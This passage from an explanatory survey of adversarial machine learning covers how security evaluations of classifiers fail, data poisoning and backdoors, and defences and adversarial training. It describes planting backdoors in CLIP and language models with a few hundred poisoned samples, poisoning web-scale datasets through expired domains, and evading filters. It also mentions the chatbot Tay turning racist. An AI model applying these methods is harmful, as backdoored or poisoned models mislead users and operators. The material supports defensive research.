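The attacker in this test doesn't know the training data or the classifier's parameters, but the test is still pessimistic because her poisoned packets have exactly the features of the intrusions in the test set, as if one person had planned them all in advance. One per cent of the training set is about 200 packets, roughly the number of intrusions to imitate. An attacker with less precise plans might need more. If the operator trained on a full day of traffic, about 340,000 packets, the attacker would have to send about 3,400 to reach 1%. That isn't hard for someone who can reach the server, and the wide kernel reduces accuracy very little.

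### When a flat curve is misleading

Some of the three experiments give firmer results than others because their simulated attacks were closer to the worst case. Against a linear spam filter with known weights, working down the list of words is provably the best attack for a given number of changes, so the measured curve is the true worst case for that threat model. The poisoning attack rests only on a plausible argument about what would hurt the classifier most. The nearly flat curve for the wide kernel shows that this attack failed, but a better one might succeed.

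Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier still gets right under a stated attack. For a neural network, the measured figure is nearly always only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, because a stronger attack might cause more errors. A high figure can therefore result from a weak attack as well as from a strong defence, and much of the later research on testing deals with how to bring the measured figure closer to the worst case.

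### Adaptive attacks

Suppose a designer adds a step that compresses every picture before an image classifier processes it. An attack prepared against the classifier alone may then fail, because compression erases the faint changes the attack relies on. That failure would not show that the defence works, since an attacker who knows about the compression will look for changes that survive it.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the tester constructs after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of the defence and limited only by the threat model. Like the test data in ordinary evaluation, the final attack should come after all adjustments to the system. If the designer changes the defence afterwards, she shouldn't quote the old result, and she needs a new adaptive attack that takes the change into account.

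Carlini and colleagues consider tests without adaptive attacks to be of very limited use. Running a well-known attack with its default settings isn't enough, because the attack's developers chose those settings for earlier defences. They also see no justification for assuming that the attacker is unaware of the defence, and call resistance to such an attacker a bare minimum. A common problem is gradient masking, where the defence hides or distorts the gradient that the attack follows. The attack then fails even though just as many misleading inputs exist, and an attacker can often find them by querying the system or by optimising a different measure of error.

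The adaptive attacker knows everything about the system except what the designer can justify keeping secret. For Carlini and colleagues, such a secret must be easy to replace and impossible to work out by querying the system, like a cipher key. Random numbers qualify if the system draws new ones for each input. If it instead adds the same list of random numbers to every output, an attacker who can compute the expected output can find the list by subtracting that output from the observed one.

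To refute a robustness claim, a tester has to stay within the limits it sets. If a designer claims robustness to input changes with an L2 norm of up to 1.5, a tester who uses larger changes or a different norm may learn something useful about the system but hasn't refuted the claim.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got around thirteen published defences, even though the developers had tried to test them adaptively. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and they conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. A person has to work out why a particular defence might stop existing attacks and how to get past it.

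### Checking that the attack has not failed

Software can detect some common mistakes in security evaluations. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) describes six ways a gradient-based attack can fail for reasons unrelated to the strength of the defence, and proposes a check for each.

| What goes wrong | Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the system has no usable gradient | The gradient is zero or the computation returns an error | Replace that part's gradient with an approximation |
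| The gradient is too noisy to follow | Tiny random changes to the input shift the loss by 10% or more on average | Average over many random variations |
| The attack discards its own successes | It found an adversarial example on the way but returned a later, harmless input | Keep the best result |
| The attack stops too early | The loss was still improving noticeably in the last ten steps | Take more steps or larger ones |
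| The attack ignores part of the defence | The result fools a simplified copy but not the real system | Include every component in the optimisation |
| The attack gets stuck | It fails even with no limit on the size of the change | Optimise a different loss |

The last check removes the limit on how much the attacker can change an image. The attacker could then turn a picture of a dog into a picture of a cat, so a working attack has to succeed. If the attack still fails, its failure under a small limit is not evidence that the classifier is secure.

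These mistakes occurred in widely used tools and published work. Pintor and colleagues found the third in versions of a standard attack in the four most popular Python libraries for adversarial examples. The fourth occurred in two published evaluations, which stopped the attack after only 7 and 10 steps.

The tester should do the two gradient checks first, on a small random subset of inputs, because an attack with a useless gradient would waste the run. She then runs the attack on all inputs, does the next three checks, applies the remedies and repeats the attack on the affected inputs. If the attack still fails and no check gives a warning, she tries the unlimited attack. Pintor and colleagues applied their checks to image, audio and malware classifiers, but warn that passing them all doesn't rule out a stronger attack. They compare this to software testing, which can find bugs but can't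 prove there are none.

Two programs that supposedly run the same attack can also give very different results. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine image classifiers. For every picture, they recorded the smallest successful change that any of the attacks had found, and combined these records into an ideal attack. They then scored each real attack by how close its security evaluation curve came to the ideal one:

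optimality = (ρ ε₀ − S) / (ρ ε₀ − S*)

Here ρ is the accuracy without an attack, and ε₀ is the size of change at which the ideal attack fools the classifier on every picture. S and S* are the areas under the curves of the real and ideal attacks. If ρ is 0.9, ε₀ is 10, S is 4.5 and S* is 3, the attack scores (9 − 4.5) / (9 − 3) = 0.75. An attack that never succeeds scores 0, and one that matches the best known result on every picture scores 1.

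When Cinà and colleagues tested the APGD attack on a set of small images, its developers' code scored 90.9% and the version in ART, a popular library, scored 26%. The ART version started from five random points instead of one and reached its computation limit before trying small changes. The gap might have been narrower with a higher computation limit. But the developers' code doesn't always score higher. On a set of larger photographs with an L∞ limit, it scored 39.1%, while another library's version, which optimised a different loss, scored 97%.

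A designer who chose the weaker version would have overestimated her classifier's robustness without making any obvious mistake. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, a later account of the benchmark, that this also matters for regulation. The EU's AI Act sets robustness requirements for high-risk systems, and a certificate based on a poor attack would give users false confidence.

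### Several attacks on every input

None of the 102 implementations matched the ideal attack everywhere, so a tester should run several and combine their results for each input. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on pictures 1 to 60 out of 100, and another on pictures 41 to 90. The stronger attack alone leaves a robust accuracy of 40%. But an attacker can try both on every picture, and the classifier resists both on only ten, so the correct figure is 10%. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends reporting results this way instead of picking the attack with the best average.

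AutoAttack, the collection used on the deepfake detectors described earlier, combines four attacks and needs no tuning. RobustBench, a public ranking of defended image classifiers, uses it and reports robust accuracy at a single size of change. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) object to the single size because one classifier can be more accurate than another under small changes but less accurate under larger ones. They tested 30 defended classifiers on 1,000 pictures each. When they varied the size of the L2 changes, 17 of the 20 classifiers for small pictures moved by at least five places in the ranking. Some of that movement is less worrying because, with very small changes, the ranking mostly reflects accuracy on unaltered pictures. But a designer whose attacker can make larger changes than the standard size may pick the wrong classifier from the public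 ranking.

The choice of norm matters more. The figures below show the robust accuracy of two of the classifiers at the standard limit for each norm. The L1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, so it allows large changes to a few values.

| Classifier trained to resist | L∞ attack | L1 attack |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ changes | 66.7% | 7.8% |
| L1 changes | 35.7% | 51.7% |

The limits for different norms aren't equally severe, so comparing figures within a row is risky. Within each column, both classifiers face the same limit, and their ranking reverses between columns. A designer who tests only L∞ changes would choose the first classifier and have almost no protection against an attacker who makes large changes to a few pixels.

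### Stating the budget

A robust accuracy figure is meaningless without the size of change the attack was allowed, and hard to interpret without the amount of computation the attack used. Cinà and colleagues gave each attack 2,000 passes through the model per picture, counting both forward passes, which compute the model's answer, and backward passes, which compute a gradient. Counting steps would have been unfair, because some attacks use several passes per step. This limit on the tester's computation differs from the query budget of an outside attacker, who receives answers but can't compute gradients on the target.

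Scionis and colleagues, who include all three researchers who proposed the 2014 procedure, built collections of attacks for total allowances of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes. They chose the attacks using 17 classifiers and tested the collections on the other 13. Over the whole curve, the largest collection came at least as close as AutoAttack to the best known results on all 13 for L1 changes, on 12 for L2 and on 10 for L∞. It was allowed more passes than AutoAttack, which used at most about 7,000 at the standard sizes, although for L2 the smallest collection did as well on 12 of 13. At the single standard size for L∞, where AutoAttack has been used for years, the largest collection equalled or beat it on only 5 of 13, with an average difference of 0.2 percentage points, so a designer who needs only that figure has little reason to switch.

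The new collections contain only attacks that follow the gradient of a fully known model. Scionis and colleagues say that these collections don't give faithful results for defences that obscure the gradient or contain components that have no gradient. Designers still have to build their own adaptive attacks for these defences.

A short test can be enough to compare two designs. More computation can only lower a classifier's measured curve, because the tester keeps every successful attack she has already found. Suppose the current classifier has been through the full 12,000-pass test and a proposed replacement has had only 4,000 passes. If the replacement's curve is already lower at every size of change, the designer can reject it without running the remaining 8,000 passes. If its curve is higher, she has to finish the test before concluding anything, since the extra passes may lower it.

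## How can training data be protected?

Most of the tests in the previous section attack a trained classifier. An attacker who can influence the training data does damage earlier, so the designer may unknowingly test a compromised classifier. To protect the data, the designer first has to find out how an attacker could reach it.

### Routes into the training data

Anyone can contribute to a training set collected from the public web. Maintainers of large image collections often publish only a list of web addresses and captions, because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. Each designer downloads the images, sometimes years later, and gets whatever is at those addresses by then.

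Designers also pay outside labellers, who may mislabel samples or supply poisoned ones. User feedback gives outsiders similar influence. A spam filter that learns from a "report spam" button lets every account holder label training data. Biggio and Roli mention Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from conversations on Twitter. Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours because it had started making racist remarks.

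A system that retrains online keeps learning from the inputs it receives, so an attacker can poison it just by submitting inputs. The malware detection company that retrained every week on submitted files took this risk.

A designer can also import poisoning by downloading a pre-trained model. Even if she fine-tunes it (continues its training on her own, smaller data set), a backdoor planted by the supplier may survive, and she won't find it by inspecting her own data.

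### Two optimisations, one inside the other

Poisoning is a two-level problem in which the attacker chooses samples at the outer level and the learning algorithm fits the classifier's parameters to them at the inner level.

For a small model, an attacker can solve both levels of the poisoning problem together. The slope of the training objective is zero when training ends, which gives her a formula for how changing a poisoned sample will change the model's parameters. This calculation is too slow and numerically unstable for deep networks, and Biggio and Roli describe an alternative that traces the training steps backwards. Attackers of large networks can also skip the optimisation and use a simple method, such as adding the same patch to many pictures and giving them all the same wrong label.

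The self-updating face template from the first section is simple enough to work through by hand. The template w* is the average of the five stored images *x*₁ to *x*₅, so it solves this inner problem:

w* = the w that minimises (*x*₁ − w)² + (*x*₂ − w)² + … + (*x*₅ − w)²

Suppose a single number describes each face. The victim's face is 0, the attacker's is 10, and the five images stored in the template are all 0. The system admits anyone within 5 of the template, but it replaces the oldest stored image with a new one only if the new image is within 2.

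The attacker presents a fake exactly 2 beyond the current template each time. The first fake, at 2, moves the average to 0.4. The second, at 2.4, moves it to 0.88. If the victim doesn't log in meanwhile, the attack continues like this:

| Images presented | Template | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.15 | The victim's real face is now too far away to update the template |
| 9 | 5.55 | The system rejects the victim and admits the attacker |
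| 13 | 8.22 | The attacker's real face is close enough to update the template |
| 18 | 10.00 | All five stored images show the attacker |

The victim could still log in after the eighth image, so he would have no reason to complain. But his logins would have stopped correcting the template after the fourth.

### Fewer errors take fewer samples

An attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy has to change the classifier's answers on many inputs, while the clean samples train it to answer correctly. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) found that larger training sets seemed harder to poison this way, even when the poisoned share stayed the same. The designer is also likely to notice the attack, because the classifier does worse on ordinary test data.

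An attacker needs far fewer samples to change the answer for one chosen input. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) attacked CLIP, a type of model that learns by matching pictures to their captions. It classifies a picture by picking the closest phrase from a set, such as "a photo of a cat". Carlini and Terzis paired copies of one picture with captions about a wrong class and added them to a collection of 3 million captioned pictures. When they added only three of these pairs, 40% of the models they trained gave the picture the intended wrong label.

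Unlike an attack on one specific picture, a backdoor works on any picture that carries the trigger, so the attacker does not have to know the picture in advance. Carlini and Terzis used a small checkerboard patch covering less than 1% of the picture as the trigger. With 300 poisoned samples in the same collection, about half of their attempts to make the model misclassify patched pictures succeeded. Neither kind of attack significantly lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures, so testing the model on such pictures would not have revealed them.

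### Buying a place in a web-scale collection

These experiments assumed that the attacker could insert her samples. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. When the owner of a web domain stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and put different pictures at the addresses listed in a dataset, while the dataset keeps the original captions. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned pictures.

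Face collections were more exposed because they were older. Carlini and colleagues examined three and found that between 3.7% and 6.5% of the pictures were on expired domains. An attacker with $1,000 could have bought control of at least 0.17% of the pictures in each collection.

Buying a domain doesn't let the attacker change the captions, so Carlini and colleagues tested whether changing the pictures alone was enough. In their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 pictures whose captions already mentioned the class they wanted. The model trained on this copy misclassified the chosen picture in 60% of cases. They also bought some of the expired domains and recorded who requested the missing pictures. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They looked for signs of earlier attacks of this kind and found none.

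### Does a larger training set dilute the poison?

If an attacker has to poison a fixed share of the data, the designer can make the attack harder by collecting more. If she needs only a fixed number of samples, extra data give no protection and may give her more opportunities to insert them. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) mentions a theoretical attack between these extremes, in which the number grows roughly with the square root of the size of the training set. Suppose an attack needs 300 poisoned samples in a set of 1 million:

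| What the attacker needs | Poisoned samples in a set of 100 million |
|---|---|
| A fixed share | 30,000 |
| A number growing with the square root | 3,000 |
| A fixed number | 300 |

In the largest experiment on this question, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They tried to plant a backdoor that would make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. In fine-tuning experiments with a different backdoor, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made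 little difference. *SilentCall* (2026) also found that the number of poisoned examples, rather than their share, mattered when fine-tuning a language model, but its backdoor never worked with fewer than 750.

Evidence for image recognition is similar but smaller in scale. Carlini and Terzis varied the size of CLIP's training set from 50,000 to 3 million pictures, and 300 poisoned samples produced an equally strong backdoor at every size. With 75 samples, the backdoor was just as strong up to about a million pictures, but weaker at 2 and 3 million. They measured its strength by how similar the model rated two pictures with the trigger, which is less direct than counting wrong labels. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025), which poisoned captions, found that success rose quickly once enough samples were poisoned and then levelled off. These results suggest that the number of poisoned samples needed grows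 much more slowly than the training set, at least for CLIP and up to several million pictures.

These results don't carry over to every recognition system. In the naive Bayes spam filter described earlier, more data does dilute the poison, because the filter only counts words. The word "thesis" occurs in 8% of legitimate mail and 1% of spam. If the archive holds 10,000 spam messages, an attacker who adds 700 more containing "thesis" raises its frequency in spam to about 7.5%, and the word loses almost all its weight. With a million spam messages, the attacker would need to add 70,000.

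*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) offers an explanation for the difference. Let π be the poisoned share of one class and α the strength of the trigger. For a linear classifier, the attack's success depends on πα², so if π falls to a hundredth of its value, the trigger must be ten times as strong for the attack to succeed equally well. A network that learns its own features can develop a detector for the trigger. Success then depends on πα⁴, and the same fall in π requires a trigger only about 3.2 times as strong. In experiments on images of digits, clothing and small colour photographs, the attacker always needed a weaker trigger when the network could learn its features than when they were frozen.

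This theory is consistent with attacks that need few poisoned samples even when the training set is large, but it doesn't predict that the number needed stays constant as the set grows. If the training set grows a hundredfold and the number of poisoned samples stays the same, the trigger has to be 3.2 times as strong. The theory also describes a single artificial neuron trained on idealised data, so the exact exponents may not hold for large networks.

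An attacker can need very few poisoned samples if the trigger is well designed. *Checkerboard* (2026) describes a clean-label attack in which a single poisoned picture gave a 74.41% success rate on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. A stronger trigger at test time raised the rate to 95.87%. On a set of larger photographs with 520 poisoned pictures, reducing the trigger's strength during training by a third lowered the success rate from 88.95% to 50.34%. A threat model should therefore state how visible the trigger may be and how many samples the attacker can insert, because a percentage alone can make a large training set look safer than it is.

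### Recording and verifying where data come from

A provenance record lists who supplied each sample, when, and by what route. It lets the designer limit how much any one source contributes and remove everything from a source that turns out to be malicious. This works only if attackers can't easily pose as many separate sources. A strict limit can also lower accuracy by excluding useful samples from a large, honest contributor.

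For downloaded files, the maintainer can publish a cryptographic hash of each one, a short code that changes if the file changes at all. The designer computes the hash of each picture she downloads and discards the picture if its hash doesn't match the published one. Carlini and colleagues recommended this after their study, and the maintainers of six collections adopted it. It stops the expired-domain attack as long as the maintainer is honest and the picture was clean when first collected.

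Hash checks also reject pictures with harmless changes. Carlini and colleagues checked a collection of 3.3 million captioned pictures five years after first downloading it. About 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, because many websites had resized or recompressed their pictures. Enforcing the check would discard 62% of the available pictures and probably make the classifier less accurate. A perceptual hash tolerates small changes, but an attacker can craft a poisoned picture with the same perceptual hash as the original.

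Hashes don't help with pages that people are supposed to edit. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles by making edits just before the regular snapshot that model developers download. Volunteers might undo the edits minutes later, but the snapshot would keep them. Waiting a day and applying corrections from trusted editors would catch about 90% of malicious edits, compared with 50% after five minutes. However, some poisoned samples look normal to people, so editors wouldn't know to correct them.

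### Filtering samples before training

Biggio and Roli argue that poisoned samples must differ from the rest of the training data, since otherwise they would have no effect. Data sanitisation therefore finds and removes outliers. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, found that a poisoned CLIP model places backdoor samples in unusually empty neighbourhoods. A detector can compare the distance from a sample to its nearest neighbours with the distances between those neighbours and their own. If the first averages 2 and the second 0.5, the sample is in a region much emptier than its surroundings.

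Older detectors based on this idea caught the poisoned samples, while detectors built specifically for backdoors failed. Huang and colleagues could clean several million pictures in 15 minutes on four graphics processors. In one widely used collection, they also found a backdoor that nobody seemed to have planted deliberately and that a popular public model had learned.

An outlier filter also removes rare but genuine samples, so accuracy may fall most on unusual inputs. An attacker who knows about the filter can try to place her samples in crowded regions, or insert enough similar ones to form a crowded region of their own. Simple filters, such as the one for known intrusions in the previous section, fail more easily. Carlini and Terzis point out that an attacker can get past a check for duplicate pictures by adding slight noise to each copy.

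The designer can test how a sample affects the classifier before accepting it. She trains one classifier with the sample and one without, and compares them on a small set of trusted data. For example, she rejects a new email if training on it would make a spam filter block 12 more legitimate messages out of 1,000. Testing every sample in a large collection separately would mean retraining millions of times, so she would have to test in batches and might discard many good samples along with a few bad ones. A new kind of legitimate mail might also lower accuracy at first, and rejecting it would leave the filter out of date.

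Trusted data reveal a sample's effect only if they contain inputs that the sample affects. A backdoor affects inputs with the trigger, which the designer doesn't know. In Seddik and Seddik's model, the change in accuracy on clean inputs shrinks with the square of the poisoned share, so a tenth as much poison causes only about a hundredth of the change. An attacker can also divide the damage among many samples, as in the face example, where each image moved the template by less than 1.

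### Robust estimation

Robust estimation limits the influence of outliers without removing them. The median is the simplest example. If two of five numbers are fake, the median stays within the range of the three genuine ones, but a single extreme fake can move the average as far as the attacker likes.

But the median does not protect the face template. Suppose the system used the median of the five stored images and the attacker again presented fakes 2 beyond the template. The first two would have no effect, but the third would move the template from 0 to 2. After nine, it would be at 6, slightly further than the average had moved. Robust methods assume that most of the data, or some known share, are clean. That holds for a large archive with a few bad samples, but in the face system the attacker soon supplies most of the stored images.

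A fixed reference would be more useful. The system could keep the enrolment photograph and refuse any update that moved the template more than 3 away from it. The attacker's face, which is 10 from the photograph, would then always be at least 7 from the template, so she could never get in. However, the template couldn't follow large genuine changes, so the system would reject some users as they aged until they enrolled again. In other classifiers, robust methods can lower accuracy on rare genuine samples because they limit the influence of those samples as well as malicious ones.

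### Detecting and removing backdoors

If poisoned samples get through, the designer can look for signs of a backdoor during or after training. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) uses a separate CLIP model to help find suspicious samples and retrain the classifier. The defence reduced the success rate of a backdoor attack designed to evade it from 95.9% to 2.4%, while accuracy on clean inputs fell from 93.7% to 93.2%. The defence also worked when the CLIP model itself had a backdoor, though that test used a simple, fixed trigger.

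The defence's developers designed these tests themselves. Thirteen defences against adversarial examples had also passed their developers' own adaptive tests before Tramèr and colleagues broke them, so a designer should not rely on the 2.4% figure until independent researchers have tested this defence with their own attacks.

Another way to find a backdoor is to learn what its trigger looks like. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) reports that, in experiments with language models, a defender needed about as many labelled examples to learn the trigger as the attacker needed poisoned examples to implant the backdoor. The defender's examples were correctly labelled by whether they would activate the backdoor, and a designer facing an unknown trigger doesn't have such labels.

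Further training on clean data may weaken a backdoor. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how it was inserted, but they warn against drawing firm conclusions from the few cases they tested. Defence is harder if the model's supplier is the attacker. Seddik and Seddik cite work by Goldwasser and colleagues showing that an attacker can plant undetectable backdoors in sufficiently flexible models.

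### Voting over separate partitions

The defences described so far depend on assumptions about what poisoned data look like, where they come from or what they do. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) gives a guarantee that depends only on how many samples the attacker inserts or deletes. The designer divides the training data into non-overlapping partitions, trains a separate classifier on each, and has them vote on every input.

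Suppose there are 50 partitions, and on a certain picture 32 classifiers vote for "stop sign" and 18 for "speed limit". A poisoned sample ends up in only one partition, so it can change only one vote. Even if that classifier switches from the leading class to the other, the lead shrinks by just two. After six poisoned samples, the vote is at worst 26 to 24, and the answer is still "stop sign". A seventh could produce a 25–25 tie. In general, with n₁ votes for the leading class and n₂ for the runner-up, the answer is safe from r inserted samples if

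n₁ − n₂ > 2r

The designer must assign each sample to a partition by a rule that depends only on the sample itself, such as its hash. If she assigned them in order, one insertion could shift all the later samples into different partitions and affect every classifier. With the hash rule, altering a sample can affect two partitions, the one it leaves and the one it joins, so the same lead of 14 votes protects against only three altered samples.

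The guarantee is that poisoning can't change the classifier's answer, though the answer may still be wrong. It also covers backdoors, but only if the trigger wouldn't fool the classifier without poisoned training data. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states this assumption.

Levine and Feizi's method guaranteed the answers for at least half of the test pictures against more than 500 inserted samples on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs. The method reduces clean accuracy because each classifier learns from a small part of the data. Splitting 50,000 training pictures into 50 partitions leaves 1,000 for each classifier, which may be enough to recognise digits but is very little for photographs. The system also has to run all 50 classifiers on every input. *Improved Certified Defenses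 against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each sample in several classifiers, but each classifier still has to train on a small part of the data.

Voting guarantees are hard to apply to web-scale training data. Carlini and Terzis used 300 poisoned samples, and to guarantee an answer against that many, the designer would need a lead of at least 601 votes, and so at least 601 partitions even if every classifier agreed. Dividing 3 million captioned pictures among 601 models leaves about 5,000 for each, a tenth of the smallest training set they tried. No defence discussed here combines a guarantee against several hundred poisoned samples with the accuracy that makes such large collections worth using.

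Fine-tuning creates a further problem, because voting protects only the data that the designer divides. If she starts all 50 classifiers from the same downloaded network to make up for the small partitions, a backdoor in that network could change all 50 votes. She could use networks from several suppliers, but the suppliers may have trained them on the same web pages.

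## How far can training and model choice make a classifier robust?

A classifier trained on clean data can still be easy to evade. Biggio and colleagues compared eight spam filters trained on untampered mail, and all of them failed once the spammer could change enough words. Designers can reduce this weakness through the model they choose and the way they train it.

### Spreading the weight over many features

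In the five-word spam filter from the section on security evaluation, the spammer needed only two changes to get a message with a score of 3.5 through, because two words had large weights. Suppose the designer instead gives each of the three spam words a weight of +1.5 and each good word −1.5, and keeps the bias at −1.0. The same message still scores 3 × 1.5 − 1.0 = 3.5, but each change now lowers the score by at most 1.5. The score falls to 2.0, then 0.5, then −1.0, so the spammer needs three changes.

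With k changes, an attacker can lower a linear filter's score by at most the sum of the k largest weights, ignoring their signs. Even weights keep that sum small. They don't help against an attacker who can change every feature a little. If each feature can move by up to ε, the score can fall by

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

so the total weight matters and its distribution doesn't. Suppose one classifier puts a weight of 2 on a single feature and ignores the rest, while another puts a weight of 1 on each of three features. An attacker who can change one feature by 1 takes 2 off the first classifier's score and 1 off the second's. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.5 takes off 1 and 1.5. Even weighting therefore suits a spammer with a limited number of words, but may be the wrong choice against faint changes to a whole picture.

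A designer can get more even weights by training several linear classifiers and averaging them, which gives a linear classifier whose weights are the averages of theirs. In the random subspace method, each classifier is trained on a random subset of the features. Suppose "prize" and "free" usually occur together in spam, and a filter trained on both gives them weights of 2.5 and 0.5. A filter trained without "prize" has to rely on "free" and gives it 2.6, and one trained without "free" gives "prize" 2.8. Averaged over the three filters, the weights are about 1.8 for "prize" and 1.0 for "free", so hiding "prize" helps the spammer less than it would against the first filter alone.

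Bagging instead trains each classifier on a random sample of the training examples, drawn with replacement, which leaves out about 37% of them. If a few odd messages give one word a large weight, many of the classifiers will train without some of those messages. In *Multiple Classifier Systems for Robust Classifier Design in Adversarial Environments*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010) tested both methods on linear classifiers and claimed only that their results gave some hints that ensembles could be useful.

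An ensemble adds little if its members fail on the same inputs. Suppose an altered picture has a 20% chance of fooling each of nine networks, which decide by majority vote. The majority would be wrong only 2% of the time if the networks' errors were independent, but 20% of the time, as often as a single network, if they all failed on the same pictures. Attacks often transfer between networks trained on similar data, so independence is a poor assumption. An attacker who knows the ensemble can also search for a change that fools most of its members at once.

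### Training on attacked inputs

Adversarial training means attacking the classifier while it is still learning and training it to give the right answer anyway. The designer solves this problem:

minimise over w the average, over all training examples (*x*, y), of

[ the highest L(f_w(*x* + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

Here *x* is a picture, *y* its correct label, *w* the classifier's parameters and *L* the loss. In the inner part, the attacker looks for the allowed change δ that raises the loss most. The outer part is ordinary training on the altered pictures. Researchers call this a min-max problem.

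A classifier with two features can illustrate one training step. It recognises a stop sign if the score **w · x** is positive. The picture shows a stop sign and has features **x** = (0.6, 0.5). The current weights are **w** = (3, −1), so the score is 1.8 − 0.5 = 1.3. The attacker may change each feature by up to 0.2. She lowers the score most by lowering the first feature and raising the second, which gives (0.4, 0.7) and a score of 0.5.

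The learning algorithm now adjusts the weights to raise the score of the altered picture. With logistic loss and a learning rate of 1, it multiplies the altered features by 1/(1 + e^0.5), or about 0.38, and adds the result to the weights. The weights become (3.151, −0.736), and the lowest score the attacker can force rises from 0.5 to 0.75. An ordinary training step on the unaltered picture would have raised that lowest score only to 0.63.

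The designer of a neural network can't work out the worst change to an input directly from the weights, so she searches for it by running an attack, usually projected gradient descent (PGD). In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) start with a small random change to each picture and then take ten steps. Each step moves every pixel value 2 levels in the direction that raises the loss and cuts any total change above 8 levels back to 8. They estimate that a training step then takes nine times the normal computation.

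Training with a one-step attack takes much less computation than training with a multi-step one, but the network can learn to resist that particular step while remaining vulnerable to attacks with several steps. This failure is called catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast training method that failed this way in half its runs. With an added safeguard, all four runs on CIFAR-10 avoided the failure, with an average robust accuracy of 50.45%. Four runs without the safeguard would all avoid it by chance about one time in sixteen, so the safeguard needs more trials, but the result shows what a small network can reach with little computation.

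### The record since 2018

The figures below, from the public ranking RobustBench, show results on CIFAR-10 over several years. Each attack may change pixel values by up to 8 on the scale of 0 to 255, a limit written as 8/255. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered pictures. For the last entry, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (*MeanSparse*, 2024) modified the network that Bartoldson and colleagues had trained.

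| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Madry and colleagues, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best entry in late 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Amini and colleagues, 2024 | 93.63% | 75.28% |

The best score rose by almost 22 percentage points between 2018 and late 2020 and by 9 points over the next four years, but has not changed since. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found no entry newer than 2024 in the ranking as of July 2026. The lack of newer entries may partly reflect declining interest in the benchmark.

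Amini and colleagues' method also leads the other three rankings that Bunzel examined. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 87.28% against L2 changes of up to 0.5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten, it is 44.78% against changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, it is 62.12%, but the attacker may change each value by only 4/255.

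Robust accuracy depends heavily on how much the attacker is allowed to change the input. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a small adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 had a robust accuracy of 46.95% at a limit of 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255, where random guessing would score 10%.

### Can more data and computation close the gap?

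The best networks needed far more data than CIFAR-10 contains. Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million different pictures from an image generator, 6,000 times the number of real training pictures, and mixed in one real picture for every seven generated ones. Training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

They also trained many smaller networks to find out how robustness depends on network size, the amount of data and the quality of the artificial pictures. With the same computation as the previous record holder, a network less than a third of its size scored about one point higher. But their equations predict that robust accuracy will level off at around 90%, and that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time.

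Some of the remaining errors may come from invalid test pictures rather than weaknesses in the network. Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 altered test pictures that their best network had misclassified and showed them to three members of their team and to GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model. They judged 727 of the pictures invalid, because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or made it look like another class. Without those pictures, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%.

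Assuming people would classify all the other test pictures correctly, their average accuracy on the whole altered set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The network's accuracy is 26 points below 100% but, on that estimate, 17 points below people's. Three researchers looking at tiny pictures can't establish how well people perform, and the attack targeted the network rather than them. Even so, the study suggests that 100% is the wrong target for this test.

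### A guarantee from noise

A classifier's measured robust accuracy can fall when someone finds a better attack. For an individual input, randomised smoothing gives a guarantee that no later attack can overturn. NIST (2025) credits Lecuyer and colleagues with the idea and Cohen and colleagues with improving it.

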